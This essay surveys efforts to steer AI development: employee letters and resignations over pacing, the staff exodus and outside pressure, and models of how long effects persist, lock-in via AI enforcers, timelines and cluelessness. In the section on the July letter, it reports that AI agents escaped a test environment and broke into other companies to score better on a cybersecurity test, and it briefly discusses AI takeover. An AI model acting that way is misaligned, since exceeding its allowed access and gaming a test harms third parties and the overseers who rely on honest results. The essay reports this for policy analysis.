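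The scarcity of AI engineers may now be ending in a way that Belfield didn't consider. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. A company loses less when engineers quit if it needs them less, so employees who want to use this kind of leverage probably have more of it now than they will in two years.

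### Pressure from outside

People without a job or a vote at a company can still pressure it if they can reach someone able to punish or reward its behavior, such as a customer, a recruit, a court or a regulator.

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company apologized within days and released former employees from the agreements. Staff had an obvious personal interest in the change, and OpenAI, which was competing for recruits, had little to lose by giving way. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees, academics and civic groups objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control, citing its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaigners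 could not block the plan themselves, but they gave the attorneys general, who could, reasons to intervene.

Outside pressure fails when nobody with authority acts on it, or when outsiders can't see what they would object to. Contracts and corporate charters are therefore easier to influence than training methods.

### The charge that worried people built what they feared

Founding a company gives someone full formal power over it, at least at the start. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) mainly argues that people who feared superintelligent AI inspired others to build it. They spent two decades trying to warn the world, and in doing so persuaded rich and talented people that such AI was possible and immensely powerful. Landau-Taylor writes that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might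 have this effect. Both said it was entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would be larger.

The evidence he gives is a series of connections between the movement and the companies:

| Landau-Taylor's claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| DeepMind relied on the movement's donors for its early funding, and its founder met Peter Thiel at an event held by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute | Largely right. Demis Hassabis has described meeting Thiel at the institute's 2010 summit, and both Thiel's fund and the donor Jaan Tallinn invested |
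| Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders | Altman agrees. He wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai" |
| A 2015 conference run by the Future of Life Institute, "an Open Philanthropy-funded organization," prompted OpenAI's founding | Elon Musk and Sutskever did take part. But Open Philanthropy first funded the institute about seven months after the conference |
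| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat | Right |
| FTX, the exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic | Right. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first funding round, which Landau-Taylor doesn't mention |
| Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei, control Anthropic | Wrong. She is one of seven co-founders who share control, and the trust elects most of the board |

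So the connections are mostly real. They show that worried people helped start these companies, but not how much later powerful AI would have arrived if they had stayed out. (The essay also blames them for training and recruiting many of the companies' researchers, which is plausible but hard to measure.)

One reply is that someone would have built the technology anyway. Google started its own deep learning group in 2011. The University of Toronto researchers who built AlexNet weren't trying to prevent human extinction, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu soon bid against one another to hire them. Altman made the same argument before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Musk that was later released in a lawsuit. He doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first."

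This is convincing for DeepMind, since money arrived everywhere once neural networks worked. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which bet on ever larger language models before its competitors did and then started the public race by releasing ChatGPT. Informed guesses about how much ChatGPT alone sped up the arrival of human-level AI range from one to sixteen weeks. Adding a third and fourth serious competitor may have done more harm than that speedup, because every additional company makes it harder for the others to slow down together.

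Defenders also answer that the founders' concerns changed what the companies do. A company may speed up AI only slightly, because others would have built similar systems soon anyway, and still greatly improve how AI is developed, because it behaves differently from its competitors. Anthropic published the first safety framework, which competitors imitated, and it refused the Pentagon even though this hurt the company. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top." He also argues that when recruits say they chose a company for its safety practices, its competitors copy those practices to attract recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Companies that compete on safety still compete on capability, and each strong new model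 gives competitors a reason to hurry. Anthropic itself cited competition when it dropped most of its promise to stop.

Landau-Taylor expected history to repeat itself in Washington. He thought that if campaigners convinced the US government that AI was too powerful for private companies, the government would develop it for the military. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Pentagon did push for fewer limits on military use. But officials also used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A government that takes AI seriously can evidently restrict it and pursue its military use at the same time.

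### From the July letter to the November proposals

By the summer of 2026, companies and employees were asking for a way to slow AI development. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did this to score better on a cybersecurity test.

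A week later, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could control, and that it was too risky for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day and more than 1,300 by September.

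The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Company leaders also signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety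 team, added that more senior employees were more worried.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected the pressure of the race to make it do so. By then, his post had more than 115 million views. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had quit shortly before with a similar warning and attracted far less attention.

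On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay explaining that he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He said Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and eventually governments everywhere to do the same.

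*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei. Two days after the essay, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills then before Congress, one of which would let the commerce secretary restrict a developer that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. On September 29 the companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

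By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken," and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published a post urging people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies.

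Amodei followed on November 30 with proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He starts from the belief that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, which is the assumption behind any attempt to steer it. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The law would let the government block training or release, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

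Anthropic had already moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January and transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). It had also begun a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

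David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the legislative plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. His reply appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. This objection would be strong against a law that covered everyone, but Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most of those businesses would therefore be exempt unless Congress defined the frontier badly.

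Others thought the plan was too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

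### What the letter can be shown to have caused

The executives' calls, the evaluators, the delayed training run and the resignations all came after the employees' letter. But OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the letter, and that news alone would have given people a reason to do many of the same things.

| What followed | Evidence that the letter contributed | Other likely causes |
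|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while investigating incidents | Nolan's September report calls this partly a response to the letter or the worries behind it | Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI's pause |
| Amodei's September essay | He had signed the letter, and the essay uses its title phrase and links to it | The two reasons he gives are faster AI progress and the break-in. Anthropic had also called for a pause mechanism in June |
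| Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Altman used the same phrase | Amodei's essay, and Hassabis's own proposal in July for a body to test frontier models |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | No direct evidence | Anthropic's stated reasons are to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

State lawmakers are another possible influence. On September 4, eight days before Amodei's essay, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Coxon's resignation also came days before the essay. Because so many possible causes came so close together, we can't tell from their order alone how much any one of them mattered.

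The letter's clearest effect was to make "pacing" the word that executives and commentators used for something between a pause and business as usual. It may also have changed what people in the industry knew about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This could matter a great deal if managers had been racing partly because they assumed everyone else wanted to. It is also less risky for an executive to call for restraint after more than a thousand people in the industry have done so.

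The signatories asked the US government for help and hadn't received much. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described three companies pleading for strict limits on the same day, and noted that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

The employees of 2026 had much more agreement from their bosses than those who signed the Maven letter in 2018, but they achieved less. The Maven employees asked one company to give up one contract, which its managers could do by themselves. The later group asked for something no company could provide alone, and getting it depended on a president who called the danger a hoax.

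Even the steps a company can take by itself are hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of its training run and the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less of a response to events that month. Outside evaluators could settle such questions if they get the access that Amodei and Altman promised.

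### Staying or leaving

Bengio's advice and Dafoe's choice to join DeepMind can't both be right for everyone. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, leaving an organization, from *voice*, trying to change it. The two compete because people who have left can no longer argue in the organization's meetings.

Suppose 60 of a company's 200 researchers would insist on a costly safety test. If 30 of those 60 resign and one in ten of their replacements would insist on the test, the number falls to 33, and the share from 30 to about 17 percent. The company may then be less careful, which is the risk of leaving one at a time when replacements are available. If the departures leave the company unable to train its next model, or persuade lawmakers to act, they could easily do more good than harm.

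Coxon's case suggests that people who leave a company and people who stay can also reinforce each other. As a researcher four months into the job, he probably could not have changed Anthropic's strategy from inside, and resigning gave him an audience of millions. A former employee's warning is easy to dismiss as a personal grievance or a misunderstanding, but Coxon's became harder to dismiss when Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and knew its safety research well, said publicly that much of it was true.

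## Whether the effects last for decades or longer

The total value of a change depends as much on how long it lasts as on how good it is in any one year. Jacob Coxon's warning reached millions of people within days, but a warning, a norm or a training method can stop mattering within a few years. Google's pledge on weapons lasted more than six years, and Anthropic's promise to stop training lasted less than two and a half.

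*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the long-run value of an event that brings about some feature of the world, such as a norm, into three factors. *Persistence* is how long the feature lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time during which the feature would have been absent without the event. *Significance* is the feature's average value per year during that extra time.

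added value = significance × persistence × contingency

For example, a campaign might persuade developers to keep models' reasoning readable from 2027 to 2047. Without the campaign, they would have started in 2032. Persistence is 20 years, and contingency is 5/20, or 25 percent. If the norm is worth $40 million a year during the five extra years, the campaign added $200 million. Significance, persistence and contingency correspond roughly to *v*, *T* and *s* in the formula for the value of an attempt, which also includes the chance of success.

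An event's value depends greatly on which years it adds to a feature's existence. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods, and would have existed in the second and third periods anyway. An event that adds the first and last periods is worth 9 units, but 8 of those come from the last. So if the stakes keep rising as AI becomes more powerful, making a good norm last five years longer may do far more good than starting it five years sooner. The reverse is true if the next few years are the most dangerous.

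### How quickly effects wash out

A common objection to planning for the distant future is that effects *wash out*, fading until the world is as it would have been anyway. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns this objection into a model. (Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long run.)

A difference lasts only as long as the world stays in its new state and would otherwise have stayed in the old one. A campaign for readable reasoning stops making a difference if developers abandon the practice, or if they would by then have adopted it without the campaign. Tarsney assumes that each such event has a small, constant yearly chance of happening, and adds the chances together. If there is a 3 percent yearly chance that developers abandon the practice and a 2 percent yearly chance that they would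 have adopted it anyway, the combined rate *r* is 5 percent a year.

chance that the difference remains after *t* years = *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

The average life of the difference is 1/*r*, which is 20 years at a rate of 5 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent.

| Yearly rate | Average life | Chance of lasting 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 14% | 0.03% | Practically none |
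| 5% | 20 years | 61% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A few long survivors raise these averages. At 5 percent, half of all differences are gone within 14 years.

The promises that AI companies have dropped suggest a much higher rate, but one that is too pessimistic for steering in general because it leaves out everything that has survived. Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's promise to stop training and OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team lasted a little over three years on average, which implies a rate of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, only 5 percent of promises would last a decade. The survivors left out include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies still use, and the light-water reactor, which has been the leading reactor design for about sixty years.

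Tarsney applies the model to human survival, comparing $1 million spent on preventing extinction with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. The health spending buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the spending on preventing extinction raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. If people never leave the solar system and life stays about as good as it is today, this spending does more good than the health spending only when the yearly rate of nullifying events is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If people settle other stars, the future is so much larger that the rate can be as high as just above 1 in 10,000.

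Less pessimistic numbers change the result. If $1 million reduces the danger by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today, preventing extinction comes out ahead if the rate is below about 0.6 percent a year, even if nobody settles other stars. That is still a demanding standard for a training practice or a company policy, because a new manager can quickly abolish either.

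Uncertainty about the yearly risk that a change will be undone makes long-lasting effects look more important. Suppose a change has a 99 percent chance of facing a 5 percent yearly risk and a 1 percent chance of facing a yearly risk of one in a million. Its expected life is about 10,000 years, even though it has a 98 percent chance of being gone within a century. Nearly all the expected value comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and may otherwise depend on plausible but uncertain facts about the world.

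Someone who only wants to make AI safer over the next twenty years can ignore most of this, since a change that lasts five years may easily be worth the effort. How quickly the effects fade matters much more to people who justify their work by its influence on the whole future.

### How advanced AI could stop the fading

If something prevented further change, an effect that survived until then could last almost indefinitely. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in the next few decades could prevent further change in this way. Past rulers could not preserve their values for long because they died, their successors thought differently, and new technologies or foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles.

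His main example comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.) The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain, even if the feature itself keeps changing.

Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives this AI authority over the military and police, which by then consist mostly of other AIs and robots, and stores copies of it in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. The enforcing AIs may change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original and has it check their loyalty. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts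 of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to later judges. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

Lock-in could also come from the people in charge. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy their minds into computers. They might also design the next generation, human or artificial, to agree with them, so a dictatorship would need almost no police to stay in power. Even without a dictator, people could edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable, perhaps under pressure from their neighbors.

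MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, and the essay's arguments make it plausible but don't establish the exact figure.

People who expect most effects to fade over time often make an exception for extinction, which seems permanent. MacAskill replies that extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization, and he gives aliens about a 50 percent chance of settling the region if nobody on Earth did. If both chances are 50 percent, the region has only a 25 percent chance of staying empty after human extinction,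 so preventing extinction raises the chance of a civilization here by only a quarter as much as it would if nobody could replace humans. Someone who wants humans in particular to survive therefore has to believe that a human future would be better than the alternatives. An AI takeover raises the same issue, because the AIs would probably go on to build a civilization. MacAskill sees no good reason to make such comparisons while refusing to compare two human futures.

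### What lock-in would preserve

The constitution example depends on some large assumptions. Someone has to be able to give an AI a goal and be sure that the AI has adopted it, which no developer can do today. Either one power has to become dominant or several have to agree, and every power involved has to want the arrangement to be permanent. If the AI's real goal differs from the intended one, the result might be just as permanent but not what anyone chose.

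People without authority face a more practical difficulty, because a change they make must affect what gets locked in as well as survive until then. A norm of keeping AI reasoning readable might prevent a disaster in 2030 without affecting a constitution that governments write in 2060. It could still matter indirectly, for example by helping people notice that an AI was untrustworthy before they gave it control of an army. Its long-run value would then depend on that one decision, and making the norm last another twenty years would add little.

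Philosophers also disagree about how often anyone can affect the distant future. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* (2021) suggests that longtermism holds in fewer decisions than many of its supporters think. MacAskill once argued that the present is very unlikely to be an especially influential time. Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) criticizes the arguments for that conclusion and finds the definition of "influential" ambiguous. MacAskill's recent essays are more optimistic about present influence, but in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) he admits that his proposed actions aren't "deeply vetted." There is a fairly good case that advanced AI could make some institutions nearly permanent, but a much weaker one that a particular outsider can predict which ones and improve them.

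### How soon advanced AI might arrive

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

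Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. They then extended several recent trends, most of which reached the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

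Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a median date of 2040. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AIs doing AI research with a fixed supply of computers and data could keep making one another much better. Erdil thinks the evidence for this feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence.

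Other forecasters fall between them. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little below 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

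Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive change a lot. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the end of that year the group's model put the date at 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a less demanding milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has been open about its revisions and had good reasons for them, but a date that has moved by years, in both directions, within twenty months is too unstable to plan a twenty-year career around.

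### Less time to fade, and less time to work

Lock-in need not immediately follow advanced AI. MacAskill expects the relevant technologies to appear over the following years or decades. If AI that can automate research arrives in 2027, lock-in ten years from now is conceivable. If Erdil's median is right and institutions adapt slowly, lock-in might come forty years from now or not at all.

An early lock-in makes today's changes more likely to last, but it also rules out slow methods. Someone who starts a university program may wait fifteen years before its graduates are senior enough to change what a developer does. The table assumes effects disappear at a rate of 5 percent a year.

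| | Lock-in after 10 years | Lock-in after 40 years | Average, if the early date is 50% likely | Average, if the early date is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a change made now lasts until lock-in | 61% | 14% | 37% | 23% |
| The same for a change made in 15 years | 0 | 29% | 14% | 23% |

With lock-in after forty years, the slow project does twice as well as the fast one, because its effects have fifteen fewer years in which to fade. If both dates are equally likely, the slow project has to achieve about 2.6 times as much to be worth choosing. If the early date is only 20 percent likely, the two projects are about equal. Kokotajlo and Erdil would therefore have reason to fund different work even if they agreed about everything except dates. (Their probabilities are for advanced AI, not lock-in, so this comparison is only a rough guide.)

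Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that deciding which arrival dates for advanced AI to focus on requires considering both how likely each date is and how much a given strategy would achieve if that date were correct. It finds that the second consideration doesn't clearly favor early dates. Some people argue for focusing on early dates because few people are working on the problem now and each of them matters more. But a longer wait gives people time to build movements and train researchers, and may leave governments better prepared.

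One practical argument still favors fast work. A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects projects designed for an early arrival of AI to remain mostly useful if it comes later, but projects designed for a late arrival to do less well if it comes early. The table partly supports this, since the fast project keeps some value in both cases and the slow one has none if AI comes early. Mowshowitz is more cautious. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. Few individuals can avoid both problems, but a funder with many grants can.

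### Influencing AI's goals or people's ideas

Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding both want to reduce suffering, but they disagree about whether AI deserves special attention. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Gloor calls AI the ultimate lever on the future because whoever is best at achieving goals will probably shape what happens. He argues that AI smarter than people may also be better at preserving itself and its goals, so influencing those goals beforehand could have an unusually lasting effect. He adds that some AI scenarios might involve enormous suffering, which makes the work important even to people who care little about reaching a utopia.

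Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) replies to Gloor paragraph by paragraph. Its main objection is that Gloor uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general, but then writes as if a program with excellent mental abilities would have that general ability. People achieve most of their goals with the help of machines, power stations and one another. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and they would have no more energy to run their machines. Many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can't double more than a few times. People could build more of them, but that also takes energy and equipment. Vinding also notes that computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had stayed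 fairly stable or slowed a little.

Vinding therefore expects machines to overtake people gradually, one task at a time, a view similar to Baumann's comparison of advanced AI to an economy. If so, there might never be a small set of AI systems whose goals decide everything. Vinding also accuses Gloor of moving between two claims: that altruists should try to influence a future in which technology matters enormously, and that they should work on the goals of a few programs. The first is hard to deny, but the second doesn't follow from it.

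Some of these doubts look weaker now. Vinding was skeptical that learning by trial and error would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities, but such training has since contributed to agents that do a large share of AI research. The point about physical limits has held up better, because speeding up software research doesn't by itself get power stations built. Erdil's doubts about progress with a fixed supply of computers are a more precise version of this concern.

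Vinding thinks spreading ideas may be a better way to steer technology. An idea that persuades people can influence every system they later build, so its supporters don't have to guess which system will matter or know when advanced AI will arrive. But ideas fade too, and if AI systems take over most decisions, people's beliefs will matter less unless the systems have absorbed them.

The two approaches partly overlap in the documents that tell AI models how to behave. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill calls the character of AI models the most underrated way to bring about a good future. Millions of people already ask these models for political information and personal advice, and a handful of people at a few companies decide the models' character. MacAskill also expects today's choices to set precedents for the character of superintelligence. If so, a moral philosopher who persuades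 one company to revise a few paragraphs of its document might have more lasting influence than someone who persuades a million voters. But the company can revise those paragraphs again next year, and nobody knows how much of a model's character its successors will inherit.

### When nobody knows whether an effect is good

A mistake does more harm the longer its effects last. If an attempt helps with probability *q* and otherwise does equal harm, its expected value is 2*q* − 1 times what it would be if it were certain to help. At 55 percent, that is a tenth. In the earlier example, the $2 million project with an expected benefit of $6 million covers its cost only if *q* is at least two-thirds.

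It is hard to be that confident about the distant future. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell toward, but not to, chance within about five years. No comparable collection of forecasts covers periods longer than a century. If *q* is 75 percent for a policy's effects in its first decade and 51 percent for its effects a century later, a year in that first decade contributes 25 times as much expected value as an equally important year a century later.

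Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the probability of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, and include enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. People who want to steer AI don't know which instructions to give.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness, which is harmless, from complex cluelessness, which is more serious. Anyone who drives to work slightly delays other people, which may change which children they have and so the whole of later history. This is simple cluelessness, because there is no reason to expect the result to be better or worse than if the driver had stayed at home, and the possibilities cancel out. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects,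 and nobody knows how to weigh them. Efforts to steer AI often have this problem. A better training method may prevent accidents but also attract investment, and critics say that people who warned about AI inspired others to build it.

One response is to assign a probability anyway, as Tarsney's model does. Even a slight advantage can then justify action when the stakes are large enough. In a 2021 paper, Andreas Mogensen considered people whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If a funder can only narrow *q* to between 45 and 70 percent, the $2 million project is worth somewhere between −$600,000 and $2.4 million. Mogensen examined a rule that permits any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Under this rule, the funder may either pay for the project or refuse. Mogensen found that the rule may not even rank a charity that prevents malaria above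 one that grants wishes to sick children, once one counts all the indirect effects. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the rule, but it is hard to say what should replace it.

Another response is to consider only effects in the near future. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who weighs consequences rationally relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries. Ignoring later effects makes sense if they cancel out, as in simple cluelessness, but is harder to justify when there are specific reasons to expect lasting harm.

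A funder could also try to find out whether a project would help before paying for it. At *q* = 55 percent, the $2 million project isn't worth funding. If research could first settle whether the project would help, the funder would go ahead only if it would, and would then gain $4 million after costs. The chance of that is 55 percent, so the research would be worth up to $2.2 million. In practice, research would give only a partial answer and would be worth less. Funders still have reason to study the side effects of earlier safety work, such as whether it sped up the race, before paying for more.

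MacAskill wants to avoid making today's best guesses permanent. In the interview with Wiblin, he points out that philosophers' utopias tend to look dystopian before long, and he would rather get society to a point from which it can find something better. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. For AI, this favors changes that help people notice and correct mistakes, such as outside testing, over changes that build one group's values into every model. The first kind is more likely to be good, but it also makes it easier for society to undo improvements.
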